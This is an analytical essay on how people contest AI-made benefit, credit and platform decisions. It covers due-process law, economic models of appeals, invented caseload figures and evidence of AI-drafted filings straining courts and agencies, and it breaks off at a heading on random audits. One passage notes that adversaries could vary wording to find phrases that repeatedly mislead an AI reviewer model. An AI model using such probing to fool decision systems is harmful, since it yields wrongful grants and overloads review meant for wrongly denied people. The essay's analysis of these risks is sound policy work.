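# Contesting AI decisions through audits, monitoring, class challenges and rule comment when adversaries overload individual appeals

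## How an individual appeal corrects an AI decision

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to decide, or help staff decide, large numbers of cases, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or an insurance payment, and who loses an account on a platform. Some of those decisions are wrong. The usual remedy is an individual appeal, in which an affected person asks for the decision in their own case to be reviewed and changed. The decision-maker is the agency or company that runs the system and answers for its decisions, and the reviewer is the person or second system that hears the appeal.

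A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful denial is a refusal or sanction that someone should not have received, and a wrongful grant is a benefit, permission or reinstatement given to someone with no right to it.

An individual appeal contests a single decision, while systemic contestation challenges the rule, the model or the pattern of decisions. Auditors can re-decide a random sample of cases to estimate how often the system errs. A monitoring team can track error signals and investigate when they cross a preset threshold. Lawyers can bring one class challenge for many affected people, and the public can comment on a decision rule before the decision-maker adopts or revises it. These channels have become more interesting now that AI tools let anyone, including people acting in bad faith, write persuasive appeals at almost no cost. Whether they could replace appeals depends on what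 an appeal does and why legal systems were able to offer appeals so widely.

### From decision to outcome

Suppose a woman receives a disability benefit. An AI system that re-checks eligibility classifies her latest medical report as evidence of recovery and marks the benefit for termination.

The decision-maker first has to tell the claimant that her benefit will stop, and ideally that an AI system had a part in the decision. She also needs specific reasons. A bare "not eligible" doesn't tell her what to dispute, but if she is told that the decision rests on a report from March, she can check whether that report is about the right injury. She then files an appeal, usually against a deadline, explaining what is wrong and attaching any evidence the system lacked. A reviewer either decides the case afresh (de novo review) or checks only whether the first decision had adequate support (deferential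 review). The reviewer then upholds or reverses the decision, and a reversal normally restores the benefit with arrears. The overturn rate is the share of heard appeals that end in reversal.

The sequence is much older than AI. George Eldridge, an American worker with chronic anxiety and a back condition, went through the first part of it in 1972. The Supreme Court's opinion in his case, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), describes each step. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more information. He disputed one point and told the agency that it already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped, and he had six months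 to ask for reconsideration.

If he had asked, his case could have gone through four stages of review, which the full opinion on FindLaw describes. Different staff at the state agency would usually have reconsidered it first. He could then have sought a hearing before an administrative law judge, review by an Appeals Council, and review in federal court. Every level below the court reviewed cases de novo. New evidence could be added along the way, and roughly 30 to 40 percent of the appealed cases in fiscal 1973 involved new medical examinations. Some reversals therefore rested on facts that the first officials never had, so a high overturn rate does not by itself prove that those officials were careless.

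An AI system that replaced those first officials would speed up the first stage. The later stages would still take up people's time unless the decision-maker automated them too.

### Where the right comes from

Eldridge sued instead of going through the agency's appeals. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, as the Supreme Court had held for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and set out a three-factor test that American courts have used ever since to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. Courts weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguards would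 take.

Cost thus has a formal place in the American law of appeals. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that the cost of protecting the undeserving may in the end fall on the deserving, since a welfare programme's resources are limited. A decision-maker whose reviewers were overloaded with bad-faith appeals would be quick to cite that passage. The test still stands, though there is some doubt about its future. In *Culley v. Marshall*, decided in May 2024, the US Supreme Court's majority declined to apply it to a request for a preliminary hearing over seized property, and Bloomberg Law's *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* (2024) suggested that a concurring opinion could lead to its end. The test also binds only government, since banks and platforms do not owe anyone constitutional due process.

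European law also applies to companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main personal data law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such a decision rests on a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By the time of EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according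 to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament begin only once it has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains, so the existing Article 22(3) remains the law for now.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to ask for a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements, if the system belongs to certain categories that the Act classes as high-risk. It does not oblige anyone to change the decision. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records a provisional deal of 7 May 2026 to fix new start dates for the notice duty. The amending law passed on 29 June, according to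 the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it probably has little practical force before then.

### What an appeal does

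An appeal's obvious function is to correct the individual case. If a woman lost her benefit because an AI system misread a report, a successful appeal restores it, but does nothing for anyone else whose report was misread.

An appeal can also alert the decision-maker to faults in the system. If forty reversals in a month trace back to one misread form, engineers can repair the part of the system that reads it. For this to happen, reviewers have to record why they reversed each decision, and someone has to group the reasons and pass them to the engineers. If a reviewer restores a benefit without recording the reason, the appeal corrects that case but doesn't help the engineers find the fault.

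Appeals also discipline the decision-maker, even in cases that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models an official whose preferred decision differs from the socially correct one, d*. Two parties with opposite interests can each appeal at a cost c, and the reviewer would then impose d*. A party appeals only when the decision differs from d* by more than c, so an official who foresees this stays between d* − c and d* + c. In the basic model nobody files an appeal, because the threat of one is enough to keep the official within this band, which narrows as c falls. When officials cannot predict who will appeal, some appeals do occur, and a larger penalty for reversal then keeps decisions closer to d*.

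The result weakens when only one side can appeal, as in Shavell's example of a Social Security case, where only the claimant can. The band then has a lower limit but no upper limit. An official can be as generous as he likes without anyone complaining, so appeals neither correct wrongful grants nor discipline the officials who make them. The model does not cover AI systems, which have no reputation to protect and no dislike of reversals, so the pressure has to act on the organisation behind them. If reversals have no consequences for that organisation, or if nobody there counts them, the threat of appeal provides very little discipline.

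Finally, an appeal gives the person a hearing. In *Mathews* the Court described the core of due process as an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Many people think being heard is valuable in itself, even for someone who loses, though how valuable is disputed.

### Why reviewing a few cases can be enough

Individual appeals would be unaffordable if reviewers had to examine every decision. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives the standard explanation of why they do not have to.

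Society can reduce a first tribunal's mistakes by spending more on every case or by paying for a second tribunal to re-examine only some of the decisions. The second tribunal is good value if most of the decisions it sees are wrong, but it cannot pick those out without redoing the work. The losing party can help by choosing whether to appeal, because she often has some idea whether the decision was right. The woman with the disability benefit, for example, knows whether she can stand for an hour. She can also expect a reviewer to reverse a wrong decision more readily than a right one.

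Let V be the value of a reversal to her, p her chance of winning one, and c the cost of appealing in money, time and worry. She appeals if

p × V > c.

Write p₁ for the chance of a wrongly denied person and p₂ for the lower chance of a rightly denied person. If the cost falls in the gap between their expected returns,

p₁ × V > c > p₂ × V,

then all the wrongly denied appeal and none of the rightly denied do. The reviewers see nothing but errors, and society has paid to review a small fraction of its decisions.

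In a hypothetical case, a claim is worth $2,000, and reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful denials and 10% of rightful ones. An appeal is then worth $1,800 on average to a wrongly denied person and $200 to a rightly denied one. If appealing costs $500, only the wrongly denied appeal. At $50 everybody appeals, and at $2,500 nobody does. Shavell's later *Reply to a Comment* (1996) shows that the authorities can correct both failures. A $300 fee would raise the $50 cost to $350, and a $1,000 subsidy would lower the $2,500 cost to $1,500, so in either case only the wrongly denied would appeal. This arithmetic assumes that all claimants face the same cost, but in practice a $300 fee is trivial to some and prohibitive to others.

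Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, thought the model undid itself. Suppose the separation works and only the wrongly denied appeal. A reviewer who understands this has no reason to open the file: the appeal alone proves the error, so the rational thing is to reverse every time. But then p₂ rises to equal p₁, the rightly denied start appealing, and the filing of an appeal no longer proves anything. Schwartz doubted that the resulting game had a stable solution at all. Fees could not rescue it, he argued, because the state cannot tell the two kinds of appellant apart and so cannot charge them differently. The one natural difference in cost he could think of was that lawyers might have to work harder to construct an argument for a bad appeal, and he expected that difference to be small. (A tool that drafts arguments for nothing would make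 it smaller still.)

Schwartz also objected that the model lets litigants choose whether to appeal but holds fixed the stream of cases reaching the first tribunal. He thought this understated what a better first tribunal could achieve, and so made the appeals process look better than it is.

Shavell anticipated the problem of inference in his 1995 article, which proposed that rules of procedure forbid reviewers to count the fact of an appeal as evidence. Schwartz replied that a rational reviewer who received an appeal would have no reason to obey. Shavell answered in 1996 that the teachers of civil procedure he had consulted agreed that a judge who cited the bringing of an appeal as a ground for reversal would look unseemly and might commit a reversible error. He also pointed out that his article had covered litigants with imperfect knowledge and differing costs.

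Schwartz's point that the rule does not enforce itself holds as game theory, but Shavell's account seems to describe courts better, because judges do read the record. It is less clear that the same norm would protect appeals against AI decisions. The reviewer may be a contractor with a quota, or a second model trained on past outcomes in which filing an appeal is correlated with the decision being wrong. The designers of such a review have to build the norm in.

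Real appeals are far from cleanly separating wrong decisions from right ones. About three-quarters of American court appeals fail, according to figures in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Shavell attributes this partly to appellants paying only some of the cost of an appeal. In his example, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000. The appellant gains from appealing if the chance of success is above 16%, since 16% of $250,000 is $40,000, but society gains only if it is above 40%. Appellants whose chances fall between 16% and 40% therefore file appeals that cost society more than they are worth.

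### One system in numbers

An invented system shows how partial separation works out. It decides 1,000,000 claims a year. It grants 800,000, of which 16,000 wrongly, and denies 200,000, of which 10,000 wrongly. Of those 10,000 wrongful denials, 6,000 come from one shared fault and 4,000 from scattered one-off mistakes. Reviewers can hear 10,000 appeals a year. They reverse 90% of the wrongful denials they hear and 10% of the rightful ones. Before AI tools make appealing easier, the year looks like this:

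| | Wrongly denied | Rightly denied |
|---|---|---|
| People denied | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| People who appeal | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Reviewers reverse | 2,700 | 190 |
| Reviewers uphold | 300 | 1,710 |
| People who never appeal | 7,000 | 188,100 |

The appeals correct 2,700 errors and create 190 new wrongful grants. They correct so many errors mainly because wrongly denied people are much more likely to appeal. Thirty percent of them do, compared with 1% of the rightly denied, so wrongful denials make up 61% of appeals but only 5% of all denials. If the reviewers had drawn 4,900 denials at random, they would have seen about 245 wrongful ones and corrected about 220, while mistakenly reversing about 465 rightful denials. Because appellants know about their own cases, reviewers correct about twelve times as many errors per hour as they would with random selection.

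The selection also misses many wrongly denied people, which fits Shavell's allowance for differing costs. If each claim is worth $2,000, the figures describe a population in which 30% of people could appeal for less than $1,800 and only 1% for less than $200. For most of the wrongly denied, the confusion, the paperwork and the fear of making things worse outweigh the expected gain from appealing. After a year of appeals, 7,300 of them still have nothing. The 16,000 wrongful grants also remain, because nobody appeals against a payment.

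Appeal statistics alone do not show how accurate the system is. The true rate of wrongful denial is 5%. The overturn rate on appeal, 59%, is far higher, while reversals as a share of all denials, 1.4%, are well below it. The parties in *Mathews* disagreed over similar figures. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions, the other cited an overall rate of 3.3%, and the Court treated such figures as relevant but not controlling.

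If people affected by the shared fault appeal as often as everyone else, 1,620 of the 2,700 corrections come from it. That is ample evidence of a fault, provided someone sorts the corrections by cause. If nobody does, the system repeats the fault next year, and the other 4,380 people it harmed remain without a correction.

The reviewers, meanwhile, are not stretched. They have room for 10,000 appeals, 4,900 arrive, and everyone who files gets a hearing.

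## How AI-assisted appellants strain individual appeals, and how far it has gone

Reviewers in the hypothetical benefit system have time to spare because appealing is a hassle, so only 1,900 of the 190,000 people rightly denied benefits appeal. A chatbot removes most of that hassle. Someone can type a few angry sentences and a minute later have a structured letter that cites regulations and asks for a specific remedy.

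Many people who appeal with AI's help are honest. A man whose benefit stopped for good reason may sincerely believe that the agency got it wrong. Others are capable adversaries who use AI to win decisions they are not entitled to, or to overload the review process. Both groups add to the number of appeals, and their letters look much alike.

### Cheap letters and repeated attempts

By Shavell's reasoning, someone rightly denied a $2,000 claim won't appeal if appealing costs him $500 in time and worry, but will if a chatbot cuts that to $50. The lower cost also leads wrongly denied people who had given up to appeal. But there are nineteen times as many rightly denied people as wrongly denied ones, so even if only a modest share of them appeal, they can outnumber the wrongly denied appellants.

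AI drafting also makes the letter less informative. Writing a detailed appeal used to take an appellant hours, which showed that she believed in her case and gave a busy reviewer a rough hint about where to look first. Now a detailed letter takes little effort, so the reviewer has to read a longer letter and then check the underlying record every time. Prothero (2025), in *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?*, interviewed a Missouri school superintendent who said that complaints he once dealt with in 15 minutes could now take three to four hours of staff time, because they list every law the district might conceivably have broken. This is one person's estimate, and he only suspects that a chatbot wrote the letters. The reviewers in the invented example can hear 10,000 appeals and receive 4,900, so they would have no spare capacity if the average appeal took a little over twice as long to hear,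 even if the number of appellants stayed the same.

It also becomes practical to try again. Suppose reviewers mistakenly reverse a rightful denial with probability p at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that they get it right every time in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one mistaken reversal is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of winning at least once is 36% after two attempts, 48.8% after three and 89% after ten. An appellant who found the first attempt worthwhile will usually find the next one worthwhile too, since it takes the same time and money and has the same chance of success.

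The appeals process itself can give people further attempts. George Eldridge, for example, could have had his case decided afresh three times before it reached a court. People can also try again outside the process, as when a claimant files a new claim for the same benefit or a suspended user opens a new account.

### The invented system with AI tools

Suppose that AI drafting doubles the number of wrongly denied people who appeal, from 3,000 to 6,000, and raises the number of rightly denied appellants from 1,900 to 38,000, a fifth of everyone rightly denied. Each person may appeal up to three times and stops after winning. Reviewers still reverse 90% of the wrongful denials they hear. But the better letters mislead them more often, so they now reverse 20% of rightful denials at each attempt instead of 10%.

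The table shows what would happen if the agency had enough reviewers to hear everyone. All 38,000 rightly denied appellants get a first hearing. Of these, 30,400 lose and come back, and 24,320 lose again and come back a third time, for a total of 92,720 hearings. The 6,000 wrongly denied appellants need only 6,660 hearings, because most of them win their first. Together, the two groups need about 99,400 hearings, but the agency has capacity for 10,000.

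| | Hearings | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongful grants created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 4,900 | 2,700 | 190 |
| One appeal each | 44,000 | 5,400 | 7,600 |
| Up to three independent attempts | 99,380 | 5,994 | 18,544 |
| Up to three attempts, same result every time | 106,000 | 5,400 | 7,600 |

Corrections more than double, which helps about 3,300 people who would otherwise have gone without. But reviewers also make about 18,500 wrongful grants, more than the 16,000 the system makes on its own.

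The independence assumption matters a great deal, because reviewers who read the same file under the same guidance will tend to repeat each other's judgments, right or wrong. The last row shows the extreme case, in which later hearings always repeat the first result. Wrongful grants drop to 7,600, but the number of hearings goes up because nobody wins by luck on the second try and leaves the queue. Real appeals probably fall between full independence and full repetition. If half of the rightly denied have cases that look convincing on paper and win 40% of the time at each attempt, while the other half never win, the average chance per attempt is still 20%, but the chance of winning within three attempts is 39% instead of 49%.

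Appellants can also learn from losing, which has the opposite effect. If someone rewrites the letter after each refusal and the chance of success rises from 20% to 30% to 40%, at least one of the three attempts will succeed about 66% of the time. An honest claimant needs specific reasons for a refusal to answer them, but an adversary can use the same reasons to work out what to change.

Limiting each person to one appeal would help a lot in this example. The second and third attempts account for 55,380 hearings, in which reviewers correct 594 errors and create 10,944 wrongful grants, or about eighteen for every correction. Without those attempts, there are still 44,000 appeals, more than four times what the reviewers can hear. If they hear 10,000 chosen at random, about 1,360 will come from wrongly denied people, and about 1,230 of those people will get their money back. The other 34,000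 appellants will wait. Before the AI tools, half as many wrongly denied people appealed, but 2,700 got their money back.

These results all follow from invented inputs. A ninefold rise in appellants and a doubled rate of mistaken reversals would wreck most appeals systems, but the evidence so far points to something milder.

### What public services have seen

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, made the broadest attempt to find out whether this is happening. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of submissions, caused by AI tools, that strains a service. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using a language model with web search to propose 2,288 services that might be affected and gather evidence on them. A human reviewer then decided which to keep. A case qualified only if AI could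 plausibly have made the service easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 countries qualified.

In 87% of the cases, a chatbot wrote text and a person did the rest by hand. Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some of the worst strain was in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits. Caseloads rose 55% in 2025 at some of these courts, which attributed the increase largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to over 4,000 pages.

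Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how common flooding is or that AI caused any particular surge. They collected only positive cases. Only 25 of the 84 include figures for volume over time, and some of those series were already rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials also tend to notice AI from the style of a long letter, so they could miss a surge of short, well-completed forms. Still, officials in many places, mostly with no reason to coordinate, describe the same change.

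Most of the people behind the strain seem to be ordinary users acting in good faith. Some were not, such as the Brazilians who tried to get disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. There were also a few organised campaigns. Those that Schmitz and colleagues single out sent masses of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voter registrations. This is some evidence that adversaries will flood public bodies with filings, but not that anyone has tried to bring down an appeals body. Schmitz and colleagues call the strain moderate so far, and smaller than what earlier mass campaigns of public comments caused.

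British reports from 2026 are less firmly sourced. Media Drum World used AI tools to compile its account, mainly from reporting in the Guardian. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and are now mostly around ten times that length. The leader of Enfield council described a marked rise in parking appeals, which are individual appeals in the strict sense. New claims by single claimants at the employment tribunals rose 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June, and 70,000 cases were open at the end of June.

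It is unclear how much chatbots contributed to the tribunal figure. According to City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal*, the number of open cases had already risen 32% in the year to early 2025, and the lawyer it interviewed, who complained of invalid and irrelevant AI-drafted arguments, said the system was overburdened anyway. Information requests to Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, reached a record 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous record. British officials mostly describe longer letters, with more modest growth in their number. Longer letters can still overload an office because somebody has to read each one, but a cap on the number of appeals would do little about them.

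### Self-represented litigants in American courts

Courts keep better records than councils do, and lawsuits by people without lawyers are a fair proxy for what happens when drafting becomes easier. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone representing themselves was about 11% for two decades and still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% and to 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in cases such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, while patent cases barely changed.

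Self-represented cases were as likely to finish within 180 days as before AI tools, but they produced more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on). By the second quarter of 2025, the average court was recording 158% more entries in the first 180 days of these cases than before AI tools. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of cases, but entries per self-represented case also rose by 38%, compared with 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

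Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector over 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 1% of those from 2023, rising to 18% in early 2026. They present the study as descriptive because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no group without access for comparison.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to attributing the rise in filings to AI. Filings were already climbing in 2021. Household debt grew, and people who fall behind on debts end up in court and can't afford lawyers. In 2025, when filings rose most, federal agencies were also dropping enforcement cases and losing civil rights lawyers, which would leave more people to sue without a lawyer. The paper also calls AI detectors unreliable and notes that they tend to flag non-native English speakers.

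The detector objection seems weaker, because non-native speakers also filed complaints before 2023 and the detector flagged almost nothing from those years. The share was flat up to 2023, which fits poorly with an explanation that starts with debt in 2021. The point about 2025 is harder to dismiss, because civil rights cases were among those that grew and a retreat by federal enforcers would produce the same pattern. AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise, but nobody can say how much.

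Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used overlapping records of about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same increase in the self-represented share of plaintiffs, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it. But the share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. Social Security cases are mostly requests for a court to review a refusal of benefit, so they are the closest thing in the data to an appeal against a decision like the ones in the invented system. Shah and Levy's conclusion lists benefits appeals and immigration among the categories that grew most, but their analysis puts Social Security review in the group of complex cases where the self-represented share barely moved. The federal figures are therefore good evidence that easier drafting brings new lawsuits, but poor evidence that it has brought a wave of appeals.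 They also leave out the earlier stages of review inside the Social Security Administration.

There is little sign so far that people are filing repeatedly. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of complaints with signs of AI drafting came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints. Shah and Levy mention an early check, based only on surnames, in which existing litigants filed somewhat more often but accounted for much less of the growth than newcomers did. Neither check rules out repeated attempts. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, which courts waive for people who can't pay, while someone appealing to an agency or a platform usually pays nothing.

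### Whether AI-written appeals win more often

The invented example assumes that AI doubles the rate of mistaken reversals. The best evidence that better writing wins more cases comes from complaints about American banks and lenders. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied 1,134,512 complaints submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between 2015 and 2024. The financial firm itself decides whether to offer the customer relief, which can be money or something else, such as a correction. By March 2024 a detector classed 9.8% of complaints as likely AI-written. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief in 49.3% of the likely-AI cases and 39.9% of the likely-human ones.

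That gap could simply reflect who uses chatbots. To estimate the causal effect, the paper uses two instrumental variables, which are factors that shift people's use of AI but should not affect the firm's response in any other way. These are the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both measured by postcode. Both predicted AI use. On this estimate, using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). It uses 244,407 complaints filed from December 2022 to March 2024, not the full million.

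Shin and colleagues also checked complaints from before ChatGPT, when the two measures should have had no effect on relief, and found no effect. That is reassuring, but the check can't detect a change that began after 2022 and happened to follow the same pattern across postcodes.

They also ran three experiments with 1,010 people, some of whom had worked in finance. ChatGPT rewrote real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts, and participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to offer compensation. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher in the first two experiments and 0.17 points higher in the third, where the two versions were equally long. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored about half a point higher than complaints that hadn't. Editing alone therefore raised scores by roughly a third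 to three-fifths of that difference, though paid participants' ratings may not reflect what firms do.

The study presents AI as an equaliser because it estimates that the people who used it would otherwise have done worse than others. That may well be right, but the study did not measure which complaints deserved to succeed, so the 6.9 points could consist mostly of corrected mistakes or mostly of payments to people who were owed nothing. An appeals body would need to know which, because if polished writing helps the rightly denied as much as the wrongly denied, it raises the rate of mistaken reversals and makes the invented example more realistic.

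Studies of court cases, by contrast, have not found that AI use makes litigants more likely to win. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, complaints flagged as AI-written had more legal citations per thousand words than the rest (a median of 6.0 against 4.4), but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% of finished cases against 53.6%). Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but there were only 47 such flagged cases and the difference could easily be chance. He inferred AI use from features of the text, and the same method would have flagged some complaints written before ChatGPT existed, so his flagged group mixes complaints written with and without AI. Shah and Levy looked at all self-represented cases and found that outcomes had changed little, with dismissals at about 60% of quickly resolved cases before AI tools and 63% after. Schmitz and colleagues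 found no evidence that claimants in the German social courts had become more likely to win.

The difference may come from what the decision-maker checks. A bank's complaints handler reads a short account and may find it cheaper to refund $40 than to investigate. A federal judge asks whether the facts in the complaint would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy, and better prose doesn't supply missing facts. Selection could also contribute to the difference. If people with weaker cases are more likely to use a chatbot, as the complaints study suggests, a raw comparison like Cohen-Sasson's makes AI look less helpful than it is. Either way, an appeals body is probably safer if it decides from the record rather than the appellant's letter.

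Persuasion in conversation is a separate question, and there AI systems have outperformed expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had paid preparation time and could win £1,000 prizes. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the last experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

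The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

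Participants were online survey takers giving their opinions to a stranger, whereas a reviewer has a file, a rule to apply and a reason to be sceptical. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on reviewers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effects had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading offers appeals limited protection, because a reviewer decides on the day and rarely revisits the decision. The finding about volume suggests that a word limit would remove much of the AI's advantage as well as save reading time. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* mentions ombudsmen who are already introducing limits on length.

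### When appeals would become untenable

People who call individual appeals untenable could mean that reviewers can't hear everyone within a reasonable time or that the hearings do more harm than good, and one can be true without the other.

Take harm first. Let s be the share of appeals that come from wrongly denied people, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that reviewers reverse a wrongful and a rightful denial. Let w be how bad a wrongful denial is compared with a wrongful grant. Leaving aside what the reviewers cost, a hearing does more good than harm on average if

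w × s × p₁ > (1 − s) × p₂.

Before AI tools, the invented system passed this test easily, since 61% of its appeals came from wrongly denied people. After AI tools, with one appeal each, that share falls to 13.6%, and in every hundred hearings reviewers correct about 12 wrongful denials and create about 17 wrongful grants. The appeals then do net harm if the two errors are equally bad, but net good if a wrongful denial is more than 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Most people would say that cutting off a disabled woman's income is a good deal worse than paying somebody $2,000 by mistake, so the test is still fairly easy to pass. It gets harder with three independent attempts each, because a wrongful denial then has to be more than 3.1 times as bad.

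The result also depends on p₂. If reviewers had kept their old 10% rate of mistaken reversals, a hundred hearings would produce 12 corrections and 9 wrongful grants, and appeals would pass even with w = 1. Whether appeals do harm therefore depends less on how many people file than on whether reviewers can still tell good cases from bad ones.

Adversaries can overload the appeals queue only if several conditions hold at once. The number of appeals, or the time each one takes, must grow several times over, because most agencies could absorb a 30% rise with some difficulty. Most of the added appeals must come from people with no entitlement. Those people must be able to appeal repeatedly, and each attempt's chance of success must be fairly independent of the others. The decision-maker must also be unable to add reviewers, or to discourage bad appeals, without shutting out people who were wrongly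 denied.

The first condition holds in some places if length counts. Council complaints that really are ten times as long could be enough to meet it. Documented rises in the number of filings range from 5% at Transport for London to 79% in the federal courts, well short of the ninefold rise in the example. These rises may continue. Self-represented filings in the federal courts were still accelerating at the end of the data, and the people filing now mostly use AI to write text, then handle the forms and portals themselves. AI agents that find the right form, fill it in and track the deadline would make filing even easier.

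The evidence on whether the new appellants are entitled to what they seek is thin and mixed. Good faith doesn't settle the question, since an honest person can still be rightly denied. But part of the new demand clearly comes from people whom paperwork used to deter. Schmitz and colleagues point out that some governments budget on the assumption that many eligible people will never claim; the British benefits ministry, for example, bases its budgets on past take-up. An agency that budgets this way could mistake a surge of valid claims for an attack. In the invented system, 7,000 of the 10,000 wrongly denied people never appealed, and a tool that brings 3,000 of them forward serves the purpose of an appeals process.

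Schmitz and colleagues expect friction, meaning anything that makes submitting harder, to stop most floods of filings, as it did after earlier surges. In the Netherlands, where firms were filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners, a narrow legal reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well these responses worked, and they warn that fees and in-person requirements fall hardest on poor and vulnerable people and may not deter a determined adversary.

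The $300 fee from Shavell's reply to Schwartz no longer deters rightly denied people once polished letters raise the chance of a mistaken reversal to 20%. An appeal on a $2,000 claim is then worth $400 to them, and if the letter costs $50 to write, they spend only $350 to appeal. A $400 fee would deter them, and in theory the wrongly denied would still have plenty of reason to appeal, since their chance is worth $1,800. But the woman in the disability case has just lost her income and may not have $400.

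The remaining option is to add reviewing capacity, and AI can supply some of it. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge with AI tools, nearly always for a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. Some British councils use them to summarise information and draft documents, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the interim guidance that bars American federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, or even creating a new lower court that would triage the simplest cases mostly with AI.

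If AI tools made each reviewer ten times as fast, the invented system could hear 100,000 appeals a year, enough to clear all 99,400. It would still issue all 18,500 wrongful grants, because reviewers would be faster but no more accurate. To prevent those grants, the tools would also have to help reviewers check letters against the record. An adversary would then target the records, as the Brazilian certificates show.

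If an AI reviewer made the whole decision and always gave the same answer to the same file, repeated attempts would be highly correlated, and sending an identical letter three times would gain nothing. But an adversary could easily vary the wording and record what works, and a phrase that misleads the model once would probably mislead it in every other case. Human reviewers' mistakes are more scattered, which makes them harder to exploit in bulk. In Europe, Article 22(3) of the GDPR also lets a person who contests a solely automated decision insist on human intervention. Some human reviewing time would therefore remain in the system whatever the software can do, and an adversary would try to use it up.

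## Auditing random samples of decisions

An adversary can use up reviewers' time because appellants choose which cases the reviewers hear. In an aggregate audit, an auditor draws past decisions at random, so appellants can't influence which ones reviewers see. The reviewers decide those cases again, and how often they disagree with the first decisions gives a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong.

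### How an audit works

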